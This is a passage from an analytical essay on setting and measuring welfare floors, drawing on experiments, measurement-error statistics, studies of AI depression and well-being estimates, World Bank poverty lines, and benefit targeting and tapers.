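The groups disagreed much more about the level of the floor. The 61 floors that Frohlich and Oppenheimer analysed ranged from $2,000 to $24,000 a year, with a median of $12,000. The middle half was between $10,000 and $13,000. The average floor was between $10,000 and $11,500 at each of the three North American universities and almost $20,000 in Warsaw.

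Small differences in the floor could have large effects. In one sample problem, the lowest incomes in four distributions were $12,000, $13,000, $14,000 and $15,000, and the distribution with the lowest minimum had the highest average. A floor of $12,000 would select that distribution. A floor of $12,100 would rule it out and select the one with the next highest average, raising the lowest income by $2,000 to $14,000.

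Students' general support for redistribution accounted for 44 percent of the variation in the floors, and adding the location of the experiment raised this to 57 percent. Their social and economic backgrounds explained no significant further variation. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried presenting the payments as losses from a $40 credit and removing every mention of justice. Neither change had a significant effect on the level of the floor, but each comparison had only four to seven groups on each side, so they could easily have missed an effect.

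The numbers in the materials may also have influenced the students' choices. Roughly a third of the groups chose exactly $10,000 or $12,000, the same two floors used in a sample payment slip in the book. But both are round numbers, and $10,000 was close to the poverty line, so the match does not show that the students copied them.

Some group members also disagreed with the rule they voted for. Every member personally ranked the chosen rule first in only 20 of the 76 groups that reached a required unanimous decision. The floors are probably compromises too. In Maryland, the standard deviation of the groups' floors was about $3,900. If each group had averaged the wishes of five independent members, the standard deviation of the floors individuals wanted would have been √5 times as large, or about $8,700, when the average floor was only $11,000.

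Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that the agreement on having a floor carries moral weight because people reached it without knowing how it would affect them. They don't claim this for any particular level, which they describe as the result of bargaining over the needs of the poor, the claims of people who earn more, and the incentive to work. They expect a fair floor to be lower in China than in the United States. This is weaker support than a welfare floor would need. A student who doesn't know what they will earn has a selfish reason to want insurance, and the amount they would buy can differ from the amount that others owe them. But Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that the floors were only weakly related to students' attitudes to risk, so fear of ending up with a low income is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

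Later experiments with the same four rules have found a similar preference for floors. Among 470 participants at two American sites, the floor rule had an average rank of 1.6 out of 4, and only 11 percent put Rawls's rule first. The source of income also seems to matter, since participants came closer to Rawls when researchers made pay depend mostly on an "inheritance" instead of work.

### Judging borderline cases

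Members of a group that settles on $12,000 may think that $11,900 would do almost as well. Experiments on ordinary vague words have examined more closely how sharp people think a line is. In *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach describe one that the psychologist Nicolao Bonini and colleagues published in 1999. Bonini's team asked 52 Italian speakers for the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall, and asked 56 others for the greatest height that makes it false. They did the same for other words, and in a later experiment they asked similar questions about averages, which have exact values that most people don't know.

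| Description | Average lowest value at which it applies | Average highest value at which it does not apply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall man | 179.6 cm | 164.1 cm | 15.4 cm |
| Old person | 76.6 years | 62.3 years | 14.3 years |
| Long film | 165 minutes | 122 minutes | 43 minutes |
| At least average height for an Italian man of 30 | 171.5 cm | 150.5 cm | 21.0 cm |
| At least average age for an Italian adult | 55.7 years | 35.8 years | 19.9 years |
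| At least average length for a film at the Venice festival | 131 minutes | 84 minutes | 47 minutes |

The gaps for the vague words look like borderline zones, but the gaps for the averages are even wider, and nobody thinks that a group's average height is vague. Bonini and colleagues concluded that people treat "tall" as having a sharp boundary whose location they don't know, which fits epistemicism. Alxatib and Pelletier, in *On the Psychology of Truth-Gaps*, argue that the same data better support theories on which it is neither true nor false that a borderline man is tall. People may avoid naming a number in the middle because they don't know where the boundary is, because no answer is correct there, or, as degree theorists can say, because the word applies only partly.

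Serchuk and colleagues also criticise the questions. Asking for "the smallest height" assumes that there is one, so anyone who believes that "tall" has no sharp boundary can't answer. Epistemicists believe there is a sharp boundary but that nobody knows where it is, so they should leave the space blank too. When Serchuk and colleagues ran their own version, some students left the space blank or wrote that the question was absurd.

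The questionnaire's wording was also ambiguous. It asked for the smallest height, but then told people to fill in a height at or above which it is true to call a man tall. Someone who puts the boundary at 170 cm could truthfully write 180 or even 200, because men of those heights are tall too. The matching question about falsity encouraged answers that were too low, and both effects would widen the gap. Serchuk and colleagues tested this on more than 700 Canadian students, some of whom saw the original wording and others a version that asked only for the smallest or greatest value. The clearer version gave very different results, which did not support Bonini's conclusions.

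These problems would also affect a survey about welfare. Asking one group for the lowest level at which someone has enough may give a higher θ than asking another group for the highest level at which someone does not. If the average answers were 57 and 44, the gap could come partly from cautious answers and partly from ignorance of what life at 50 is like, so some of the range between them might not be borderline. The gap would also be between two groups of people, so it would not show that any one person was unsure about that range.

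### The direction of travel

In experiments known as forced marches, psychologists have shown people colours that change gradually from blue to green and asked them to name each one. People who start at the blue end tend to change their answer at a different shade from people who start at the green end. Keeping the first colour word for longer is called hysteresis, and giving it up sooner is called enhanced contrast or negative hysteresis. Hysteresis tends to occur in most visual tasks, but some experiments on colour have found mainly enhanced contrast.

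In *Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color*, Diana Raffman argues that if order effects are an essential part of using vague colour words, the colours those words name cannot be objective properties, because a patch stays the same whatever order it appears in. She holds that vague words have many permissible stopping places. The experiments fit this account well, because people stop at different places depending on the order without seeming to misunderstand the word. But an epistemicist can reply that people are unreliable near a boundary they can't see, and that the order of the cases biases their guesses.

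If people judge welfare the way they judge colour, the order of cases could affect any floor that a system learns from human reviewers. Suppose reviewers who work down from 80 stop saying "enough" at 54, while reviewers who work up from 5 start saying it at 46. Reviewers who have just seen a series of comfortable people would then say that Omar, at 50, lacks enough, while those who have just seen a series of miserable people would say he has enough. With hysteresis, these verdicts would be reversed. Designers could show the cases in random order to keep either direction from shifting the average, but they would still get conflicting answers about Omar, even from reviewers who know his exact welfare.

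## Studies of how accurate welfare estimates are near a cut-off

Researchers usually measure welfare by asking people about it, and people's answers to the same question vary a little from one occasion to the next. The earlier examples assumed errors with a standard deviation of 4 or 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A standard deviation of 12 points is more realistic for a single survey answer, and AI systems in recent studies have mostly had larger errors than that.

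### Self-reported life satisfaction

Many surveys ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives as a whole from 0 to 10. The reliability of the answers is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between people rather than from error. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same people twice. If nobody's satisfaction has changed and the errors in their two answers are unrelated, the correlation between the answers equals the reliability.

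Reliability converts easily into points on the scale. The variance of the answers, SD², is the variance of true satisfaction plus the error variance *s*². If true differences make up a share *r* of the total, error makes up 1 − *r*, so

*s* = SD × √(1 − *r*).

With an SD of 2 and a reliability of 0.6, *s* is about 1.3 points.

That reliability is at the low end of the estimates in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018). When interviewers asked the question twice within an hour, the correlation was only 0.62. The questions in between don't seem to have been the cause, because both answers agreed equally well with what the same people had said in earlier years. Panel surveys, which return to the same people year after year, allow a better estimate, since real changes in satisfaction tend to last and errors don't. They have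 produced reliabilities of about 0.67 and 0.75. *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) combined many retest studies and found that measures of feelings were less reliable than measures of life satisfaction, because passing moods influence the answers.

The table shows how often an answer falls on the wrong side of a line for people whose true satisfaction is half a point or two points away from it. It assumes normally distributed errors and an SD of 2. The last row is hypothetical.

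| Reliability | Error *s* | Wrong side, half a point away | Wrong side, two points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.3 | 35% | 6% |
| 0.67 | 1.1 | 33% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 0.6 | 21% | Under 0.1% |

Halving the error almost eliminates mistakes about people two points from the line, but about one in five people half a point away are still misclassified. Those mistakes are tolerable if small shortfalls below the floor matter little, but not if the floor has absolute priority.

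The formula has to use the SD of the group in question. In *Single-Item Assessment of Quality of Life*, people answered a similar question twice within a very short time. Their two answers had a correlation of 0.67 and an SD of only 1.0, so *s* was about 0.6. A Japanese sample in *Stability and change in life satisfaction in Japan* had an SD of 2.34, so the same reliability would make *s* more than twice as large.

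The Japanese figures also show that a single low answer is weak evidence that someone is below the floor. The average answer was 5.78. Suppose the floor is 4, the reliability is 0.67 and satisfaction follows a bell curve. If someone answers 3, the best estimate of their true satisfaction, after allowing for the population average, is about 3.9, and the chance that it is below 4 is 53 percent.

Asking more questions reduces the error. If the errors were independent, averaging five questions would divide *s* by √5, from 1.3 to a little under 0.6. But a bad afternoon can affect all five answers, so *s* probably falls by less than that. In *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, a five-question scale had a correlation of 0.66 between two surveys six years apart, slightly higher than the correlation for a single question asked twice in an hour.

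Stable answers also don't show that a welfare estimate is accurate. Buhler, Scheling and colleagues (2026), in *Life satisfaction and domain satisfaction*, analysed 98 samples with 252,647 participants and found that people largely keep their place in the ranking over time. But applying a floor requires knowing a person's level, not just their rank. Someone who always answers 7 out of politeness, but would answer 4 if candid, looks perfectly reliable in every retest.

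Comparing people's answers with those their friends or relatives give about them can catch some errors of this kind. Lucas reports an average correlation of 0.42 between self-reports and reports by others. If each type of report had a reliability of 0.7 and both measured the same thing, the correlation would be about 0.7, so random error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Friends may miss what people feel in private, or people may misjudge their own lives, and we can't tell which from the correlation.

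### Counting people below a line

A government may want to know only how many people are below a floor. Random errors move some people's estimates across the line in each direction, but these errors usually don't cancel completely, because there are rarely equal numbers of people just above and just below the line.

Let *F*(θ) be the share of people truly below θ, and let *f* be the density of true welfare, meaning the height of its distribution at each level. Someone's recorded welfare is below θ when their true welfare is below θ − *e*, where *e* is the error. The recorded share is therefore the average of *F*(θ − *e*) over all the errors. For small errors, *F*(θ − *e*) is approximately *F*(θ) − *e* *f*(θ) + ½*e*² *f*′(θ), where *f*′(θ) is the slope of the density at the line. The errors average zero and their squares average *s*², so

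recorded share ≈ *F*(θ) + ½*s*² *f*′(θ).

If the line is on the rising side of the distribution, there are more people just above it than just below it. Errors in the estimates therefore move more people down across the line than up, and the recorded share below the line is too high. If the line is on the falling side, the recorded share is too low.

In a population whose welfare follows a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, a floor of 50 has 9.1 percent of people truly below it, but an instrument with *s* = 6 records 10.8 percent. The formula predicts an increase of 1.75 percentage points, close to the exact 1.67. With a floor of 80, the instrument records 73.2 percent below it instead of 74.8. With a floor of 70, at the peak of the curve, the recorded share is correct even though the instrument misclassifies many individuals.

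With the floor at 50, the count is also almost correct despite many individual mistakes. The instrument wrongly places 3.5 percent of the population below the floor and 1.9 percent above it, so it misclassifies 5.4 percent of people. The count is off by only 1.7 points because most of these mistakes offset each other.

In *Welfare Measurement and Measurement Error*, Chesher and Schluter (2002) derive approximations of this kind for many measures of poverty and inequality. The approximations depend on the variance of the error and the distribution of recorded welfare, but not on the shape of the error distribution. Statisticians can estimate the recorded distribution from data they already have, which makes a correction practical, though they still need an estimate of *s*. In the example, the slope of the recorded distribution at 50 implies a bias of 1.6 points, and subtracting it gives 9.2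 percent, close to the true 9.1. In the working-paper version, Chesher and Schluter (2001) apply their method to household spending in Indonesia.

Ravallion (1988), in *Expected Poverty under Risk-Induced Welfare Variability*, studied real changes in welfare, such as those caused by a bad harvest. The mathematics is similar to that of measurement error, since both spread out recorded welfare. In three Indian villages where risk and poverty were both severe, variability in food consumption had a negligible effect on the share of people who were poor. The formula predicts this wherever the density is nearly flat at the line. Ravallion found that stabilising consumption would still substantially reduce persistent poverty. Unlike a family that only appears to drop below the floor because of measurement error, a family that really does so for a year needs help that year.

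A designer might switch from a headcount rule to a shortfall rule because it treats the very worst off better, but noise always inflates the measured shortfall. An error that lowers a poor person's recorded welfare adds to the recorded shortfall, while an error that raises it can remove at most the existing shortfall. The bias is about ½*s*² *f*(θ), which is never negative. In the example with a floor at 50, noise raises the average shortfall across the whole population from 0.64 to 0.84 points, or by nearly a third.

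Analysts can still set limits on the poverty rate when *s* is unknown. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano, in *Estimating Income Poverty in the Presence of Missing Data and Measurement Error*, calculate upper and lower bounds from an upper limit on the chance of misclassifying people and further statistical assumptions. The simplest bounds are the recorded rate minus and plus that limit. Even a fairly accurate survey can leave a wide range. If the recorded rate is 10.8 percent and the survey misclassifies at most 5.4 percent of people, the true rate is between 5.4 and 16.2 percent.

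### AI estimates of life satisfaction and depression

An AI system might estimate a person's welfare from what it already knows about them, without asking. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested this with survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. They gave four language models a profile of each person, including age, income, health and perceived freedom, and asked them to predict the person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The average error ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points. An ordinary regression had an average error of 1.37, but it had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other people in the same survey and had given the language models no such training. The language models were also small or inexpensive, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer models may do better.

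Part of this error comes from the survey answers themselves. If *s* is 1.3 for a self-report, a system that estimated everyone's true satisfaction perfectly would still differ from their answers by about 1 point on average. No system can do much better than that when its estimates are compared with a single answer from each person.

All the models were most accurate for people who reported a satisfaction of 6 to 8 and least accurate for those at 4 or below, where a floor would probably be. They also understated the differences between countries. After allowing for individual circumstances, actual satisfaction varied between countries from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it, while the models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the United States. Errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues told one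 model that people in Sub-Saharan Africa tend to be less satisfied, its estimates there improved but were still too high. The added sentence also changed the model's estimates for Latin America, which the sentence didn't mention.

Most of the recent research estimates depression instead of satisfaction. Depression is only one part of welfare, but its standard questionnaires have an exact cut-off, so researchers can study measurement error at a line that isn't vague. The PHQ-9 asks about nine symptoms and is scored from 0 to 27. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts and is scored from 0 to 24. Higher scores indicate worse symptoms, and 10 is the usual threshold for a positive screen.

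Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, trained a language model to estimate PHQ-9 scores from people's first week of conversation with Ash, a mental health app. All of them work for the company that makes it. They had questionnaire scores for 3,953 users and tested the model on 422 whom it had not seen. The average error was 3.98 points. The model flagged 92 percent of users at or above the cut-off and correctly cleared 64 percent of those below it. Errors were much more common on one side of the line:

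| Questionnaire score | Users | Estimate on the wrong side of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 29 | 34% |
| 5–9 | 54 | 43% |
| 10–14 | 92 | 15% |
| 15–19 | 120 | 6% |
| 20–27 | 127 | 2% |

The model pulls its estimates towards the users' average score of about 16. This is sensible for noisy estimates as long as the average is right for the people concerned. Four-fifths of the users who completed the questionnaire scored at or above the cut-off, because people tend to seek out a mental health app when they are struggling. If a city used the same model to monitor all its residents, most of whom are not depressed, the model would pull their estimates towards an average that is too high for them and flag far too many people.

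The questionnaires also contain errors. Tieleman and colleagues had another language model look for direct contradictions between users' answers and their conversations, such as someone who reported no trouble sleeping and then described sleep problems in the app. It found contradictions in 10 percent of 750 transcripts, and in a third of the transcripts from users with the lowest scores. So some of the model's estimates that look wrong for people who seem well may be correct.

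### Errors that are the same for everyone

Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, shows how much the ratings depend on how the system is set up. Lin took 189 interviews with people who had completed the PHQ-8 and had 11 language models rate each one. Lin also varied the wording of the request, the format of the answer and other details, creating 880 different "raters". The choice of model explained 30 percent of the variance in the scores, while stable differences between the people explained 10.5 percent.

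Some models ranked people almost equally well but differed greatly in whom they flagged. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the chance that a random person above the cut-off gets a higher score than a random person below it. Two of the models had typical AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. In a group of 100 people like those in the study, 30 would have a positive questionnaire result. One model would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while the other would flag 80 and miss 1.

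The difference comes from a constant offset, like a bathroom scale that doesn't start at zero. Near the middle of the range, for each point by which a rater overestimated depression, the rater flagged about 13 more people per 100. Trivial choices could change the offset. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points.

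Because an offset is the same for everybody, a few known cases are enough to estimate it. Lin used the questionnaires of 40 people to reset each rater's threshold so that it flagged about the right share of them. Accuracy for the other participants rose from 61 to 75 percent, and the chance that two raters disagreed about someone fell from 40 to 20 percent. Using 80 people instead of 40 left the disagreement at 20 percent, because the raters ranked people differently and moving a threshold can't change a ranking. When every rater with a reasonable AUC had to select the same number of people, two of them typically still disagreed on 18 percent of the participants. If a city had a fixed number of places in a support programme, two such raters would therefore fill them with partly different people.

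Lin's findings may overstate the problem for the best current systems, because the models tested had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without writing out their reasoning. The larger models ranked people better, but their offsets were not smaller. No clinicians rated the same transcripts, so we also don't know whether clinicians would have agreed more than the models did.

### Whether systems report their uncertainty

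A system that sets its action line by the chance that someone is below the floor needs a measure of how wrong its estimates could be. Its reported chances are calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the people it gives a 30 percent chance of being below the floor really are below it. The models in the life satisfaction study and the model trained on conversations with Ash returned a single number for each person.

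Li and Zhou (2025), in *Fair Uncertainty Quantification for Depression Prediction*, produce ranges instead. Their system estimates the scores of people whose questionnaires are available, then widens its ranges until they contain the true score for 90 percent of these people. A range for a similar new person should then contain the true score about as often. They tested the system on several collections of recordings, including audio from the 189 interviews that Lin used.

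On that collection, the 90 percent ranges contained the true score at least 90 percent of the time, but they were about 20 points wide on a scale of 24. Any 20-point range on that scale starts at 4 or lower and ends at 20 or higher, so it contains the cut-off of 10. For a typical person, then, the range did not settle which side of the line they were on. Li and Zhou estimated depression from sound alone, and estimates from text seem to be more accurate. If the errors in the study of Ash users follow a bell curve, a 90 percent range around its estimates would be about 16 points wide on a scale of 27. An estimate of 20 would then be clearly above the cut-off, but an estimate of 16 would not.

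Ranges that contain the true score often enough overall may still miss it too often for some groups. With a standard method, Li and Zhou's ranges contained the true score for 96 percent of men and 91 percent of women in the same collection. Their method, which adjusts the ranges by group, reduced the gap from 4.2 points to 0.5. The test set had only 47 people, so neither gap is measured precisely, and neither sex consistently had the larger errors across their collections. A welfare system would have more groups to check, and the life satisfaction study suggests that country and income would be among the most important.

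A system can also handle uncertainty by passing difficult cases to a person. Lin kept only the decisions on which at least 80 percent of the recalibrated raters agreed. These covered 71 percent of participants, and the majority was right about 86 percent of them. But the cases set aside included almost half of the people with positive questionnaires and only about a fifth of the others. The people most in need of help were therefore the most likely to wait for a human reviewer. Whether this is a good arrangement may depend on how soon the reviewer sees them.

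Calibration also has to work in new settings. Lin subtracted the offsets from the original interviews from the ratings of 86 new ones. The typical share of people flagged fell from 51 to 23 percent, below the 34 percent who had positive questionnaires. The new interviews came from the same laboratory and differed mainly in having an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts. A national system would involve larger changes in setting.

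### What more data can and cannot fix

Averaging *n* independent readings divides the random error *s* by √*n*, so averaging ten would reduce a survey answer's error from 12 or 13 points out of 100 to about 4. An AI system that talks to someone every day could collect ten readings quickly, but the error would shrink this much only if each day's error were independent of the others.

Systematic error doesn't shrink this way, and its effects can get worse as random error falls. Suppose the floor for life satisfaction is 4 and a woman's true satisfaction is 3, but the system's estimates for her country are on average 1.5 points too high. With a random error of 2 points, the system has a 60 percent chance of placing her above the floor. Halving the random error raises that chance to 69 percent. With no random error, the system places her at 4.5 every time and never helps her.

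Averaging across different AI systems removes only the errors they don't share. In Lin's study, the average of 330 raters explained only 53 percent of the variance in questionnaire scores. Some of the unexplained variance must come from error in the questionnaire, and some probably comes from errors the models share. A system's consistency with itself doesn't show that it is accurate either. The raters gave very consistent ratings across the eight symptoms, but across all the raters this consistency was unrelated to how well they ranked people.

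An error that is constant for each person matters less when tracking that person over time. Doctors generally regard a change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 as meaningful. If all the error in the estimates for Ash users were random, the difference between two estimates would have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and a 5-point change would be hard to detect. If much of the error were constant for each person, that part would cancel out. The study has one questionnaire score per user, so it can't separate the two kinds of error. Tieleman and colleagues say that the model needs testing against changes within the same person before anyone uses it to raise alarms.

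Sometimes people can't agree whether there has been an error. Psychiatrists reviewed misclassified cases for *DepressLLM* (2025), a system that detects depression from people's accounts of their lives. They often considered the model's classification appropriate given what the person had said. In one case, one psychiatrist thought the model had treated past symptoms as current, while another thought it was right because the person kept mentioning panic and depression. Better transcripts or a longer interview might settle such a case.

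Disagreement about what welfare consists of is harder to settle. The OECD (2025) guidelines on measuring subjective well-being divide it into people's evaluation of their lives, their feelings, and eudaimonia, which includes meaning and purpose. Suppose a man caring for his sick wife rates his life 8 out of 10 and finds it deeply meaningful, but feels exhausted and sad on most days. A system that measured his evaluation perfectly could place him well above the floor, while one that measured his feelings perfectly could place him below it. Other theories use an objective list of goods, such as health and education, that count whatever the person thinks of them. Lucas notes that researchers who study subjective well-being object to such lists because people weight parts of life differently.

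The choice of theory also determines what counts as a measurement error. Among people below the depression cut-off, Lin's raters were more likely to flag those with symptoms of post-traumatic stress. That may be a fault in a depression test but useful in a welfare system, since trauma also makes people's lives worse. Designers have to decide what the number is supposed to represent before anyone can work out *s* or say how close a person is to θ.

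## Observed effects of sharp and softened lines in public programmes and AI systems

### The World Bank's new poverty line

In June 2025 the World Bank raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. Its estimate of the number of people below the line in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, although nobody had become poorer. The line rose partly because the World Bank, which adjusts its dollars for price differences between countries, had switched from 2017 to 2021 prices. US prices rose by about 11 percent between those years, so a line with the same purchasing power as the old one would have been about $2.38.

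The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains where the $3.00 comes from. Staff converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into common dollars and took the median, which was Burkina Faso's 2022 line of $3.04. They then rounded it to the nearest ten cents.

The World Bank can give a better reason for its line than Ruth's legislators gave for theirs, because $3.00 is close to a typical definition of poverty in the poorest countries. But according to Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025), those countries' national lines range from about $1.50 to $5, with clusters near $2.00 and $3.40. A median can be unstable when it falls between two clusters. If 11 countries had lines at $2.00 and 12 had lines at $3.40, the median would be $3.40, but it would drop to $2.00 if one country moved to the lower cluster. The real lines are more spread out than this,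 and World Bank researchers found that other ways of combining them gave similar results.

Even rounding the poverty line changes whether millions of people count as extremely poor. In the new data, about 545 million people lived on less than $2.40 a day in 2024 and 817 million on less than $3.00, so each cent in that range adds about 4.5 million people on average. At that rate, rounding $3.04 down to $3.00 left out roughly 18 million people. Few people would defend either figure as the true boundary of extreme poverty.

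Our World in Data separates the effect of the new line from that of the new data, using estimates for 2024:

| Data | Line | People below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | $2.15 | 692 million |
| After the update | $2.38, with the same purchasing power | About 540 million |
| After the update | $3.00 | 817 million |

The new data alone would have lowered the count by about 150 million, because they showed higher incomes among the world's poorest. The higher line then added about 277 million. The net rise of 125 million is smaller than either effect, so it understates how much the count depends on the line. Later updates left the line at $3.00 and changed the count much less. In March 2026, the World Bank (2026) put the 2024 figure at 847 million, 30 million more than its June 2025 estimate.

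### When better measurement moves the line

The World Bank's revision shows that a better instrument can change θ as well as reduce *s*, although the earlier calculations treated the floor and the measurement error as separate. New price data explain about $0.35 of the increase in the line, and most of the other $0.50 comes from higher national lines. Many of those rose because countries had improved their surveys, as Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption*.

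Low-income countries usually set their poverty lines by the cost of basic needs. They price a basket of food and add an allowance for other necessities, based on what households buy. When a more detailed questionnaire picks up spending that the old one missed, the allowance goes up. Mali's line rose from $1.95 to $3.41 and Togo's from $2.17 to $3.51. The World Bank stresses that the new international line largely reflects better measurement of basic needs, not a more ambitious standard for escaping poverty.

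Within one country, a survey change that captures more spending can be harmless, since measured consumption and the poverty line rise together. A single international line is harder to interpret because it also applies to countries whose surveys still miss a lot of spending. People there may fall below $3.00 partly because their consumption is understated, while the line is based on fuller measurement elsewhere. An AI system could have the same problem if its designers set a floor using detailed interviews and then applied it to estimates from short conversations.

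India's new survey, by contrast, lowered the count. The old questions asked about all spending over the previous 30 days. The new ones ask about seven days for perishable food and a year for some infrequent purchases, which helps people remember more. When the World Bank switched to the new kind of measure and made some other improvements, its estimate of extreme poverty in India in 2011–12 fell from 22.9 to 16.2 percent at the old line. These changes reclassified tens of millions of people as above that line.

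The India Forum's *What Lies Behind the World Bank’s Estimates of Low Poverty and Inequality* (2025) disputes the Bank's new figures for India. It argues mainly that the 2022–23 survey is not comparable with earlier ones, partly because interviewers spread the questions over three monthly visits. The Bank also counted free food from the government and left out hospital costs. The Bank argues that medical emergencies reduce what people can spend on improving their lives, while the article objects that treatment improves welfare too. More accurate records of hospital costs would not settle whether to include them in the total.

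India's poverty count still depends on which line is used, with about 34 million people below $2.15 and 75 million below $3.00 in 2022–23. But the estimated poverty rate fell steeply between 2011–12 and 2022–23, from 16.2 to 2.4 percent at the lower line and from 27.1 to 5.3 percent at the higher one. If the surveys are comparable, poverty fell at either line. It also fell worldwide in both the revised and old series, with 1.5 billion people leaving extreme poverty between 1990 and 2022 in the revised figures and 1.3 billion in the old ones.

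No family gains or loses a payment when the World Bank moves its line, which is one reason the line's arbitrariness is tolerable. The World Bank recommends using national lines to choose whom to help. Governments that do so need an estimate of each household's welfare, and in poor countries they rarely have good income records.

### Selecting households by predicted poverty

A proxy means test predicts a household's consumption from things an official can check, such as its size, the material of its roof and whether it owns a refrigerator. Statisticians fit the formula to a detailed survey of a few thousand households and then apply it to everyone who might qualify. Households whose predicted consumption falls below an action line receive the benefit.

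Kidd and Wylde (2011), in *Targeting the Poorest*, simulated proxy means tests with survey data from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. The tests missed between 44 and 55 percent of the households they were meant to reach when a programme covered the poorest fifth of the population, and between 57 and 71 percent when it covered only the poorest tenth. These errors come from the predictions alone. Real programmes also make mistakes when collecting data, and some eligible families never apply.

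A simple model shows where the mistakes fall. Suppose consumption (on a logarithmic scale) follows a bell curve, the test explains half its variation, and the programme selects the fifth of households with the lowest predictions. It then misses about 43 percent of the truly poorest fifth, close to the bottom of the range that Kidd and Wylde found. The chance of selection depends on a household's true position:

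| True position, counting from the poorest | Chance of selection |
|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 87% |
| 5th percentile | 68% |
| 10th percentile | 54% |
| 19th percentile | 38% |
| 21st percentile | 35% |
| 40th percentile | 17% |
| 80th percentile | 2% |

Errors are most common near the cut-off, where households at the 19th and 21st percentiles have almost the same chance of being selected. This unintended lottery excludes about one in eight of the very poorest households. Redrawing the cut-off between the 19th and 21st percentiles would do little for them. They need better predictions or a programme with wider coverage.

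Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A Poor Means Test?*, compared several methods of selecting households in nine African countries. They gave each method a budget that would have ended poverty if officials had known everyone's consumption. None brought the poverty rate below about three-quarters of its starting value. Simple payments based on household composition, or equal payments to everyone, did about as well as the proxy means tests. When estimates are this noisy, the choice of method may matter less than whether to select people at all.

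### Phone data in Togo

Togo's government had no up-to-date register of poor households when the COVID-19 pandemic began. It worked with the charity GiveDirectly and researchers to extend its Novissi cash programme to the country's 100 poorest cantons, using phone records to estimate poverty. The researchers surveyed some subscribers about their consumption and trained a model to predict the answers from patterns of calls, texts and mobile data. They applied the model to other subscribers, and the programme paid people whose predicted consumption was below $1.25 a day.

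Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, tested how well a model based on phone data identified people who needed aid in Togo. The phone model wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the geographic methods the government had been considering. It would have wrongly excluded 9 to 35 percent more than methods based on a full household register, but Togo had no such register. The phone model was therefore a reasonable choice in an emergency, but it was not a good reason to stop collecting better data.

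The action line was exact, but it applied to a prediction. A woman living on $1.10 a day could miss out because she used her phone like someone richer, and she would have had trouble finding out why. People without phones had no prediction.

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), a later study by some of the same researchers, measured the effects of payments that the programme had assigned at random among eligible people. In surveys, recipients reported better food security and mental health than people who had not been paid. Welfare estimates from phone data showed no similar improvement, even though related methods had predicted differences in wealth and consumption across the country reasonably well. This limit is especially relevant to a welfare floor.

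The researchers suggest that phone data are bad at detecting short-term changes among rural people who are all about equally poor. A system that intervenes at a floor has to detect these changes, both when somebody falls below the line and when help brings them back above it. An instrument may be no use for this even if it can tell a farm labourer from a city lawyer.

Predictions also go out of date. Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving Targets*, used survey data from six low- and middle-income countries and found that proxy means tests lost between 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points of accuracy a year. This happened partly because households changed after officials recorded their characteristics, and partly because the relationship between those characteristics and poverty changed. Programmes typically update their formulas only every five to eight years.

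### Cut-offs and tapers

Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after a disabled person, stops entirely when the carer's earnings pass a limit. In 2025–26 it paid £83.30 a week to carers who earned no more than £196 a week after certain deductions. A carer who earned one pound over the limit lost the whole payment and ended up £82.30 worse off.

Many carers have irregular earnings, and officials were sometimes slow to notice when someone had gone over the limit. By 2024 more than 100,000 carers owed the government money for overpayments. Their earnings were usually clear once somebody checked them. The harm came from applying a sharp limit late to earnings that fluctuate.

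Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, uses a taper instead. Above any earnings allowance, claimants lose 55 pence of benefit for each extra pound of take-home pay. If Carer's Allowance had the same taper above £196, a carer who earned £197 would lose 55 pence, and a £10 error in recorded earnings would make the payment wrong by at most £5.50.

The taper would cost more than the cut-off because payments would continue until earnings reached about £347 a week. Every carer earning between £196 and £347 would also keep only 45 pence of each additional pound, whereas most of them keep all of it under the cut-off. A steeper taper would save money but would be closer to a cut-off.

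Sharp lines also change behaviour. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) studied income thresholds in Pakistan at which a person's tax bill jumped. Unusually many taxpayers reported incomes just below the thresholds, and unusually few just above. But most of those who would have been better off with a slightly lower income did not adjust. A welfare floor could have similar effects if people can influence estimates of their welfare. The line would then cause the gap above it, so the gap could not justify the line in the way that Dougherty and Poston's moral gaps were meant to.

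VoxDev reports that the economist Lant Pritchett also suggested softening the global poverty line by adding an upper line, above which nobody could reasonably count as poor. Everyone between the two lines would be on a spectrum that development policy should address. This resembles the range in an interval floor. The statistics would represent the millions of people just above $3.00 more accurately, but a government would still have to decide how much help to give at each point.

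### NICE's cost range

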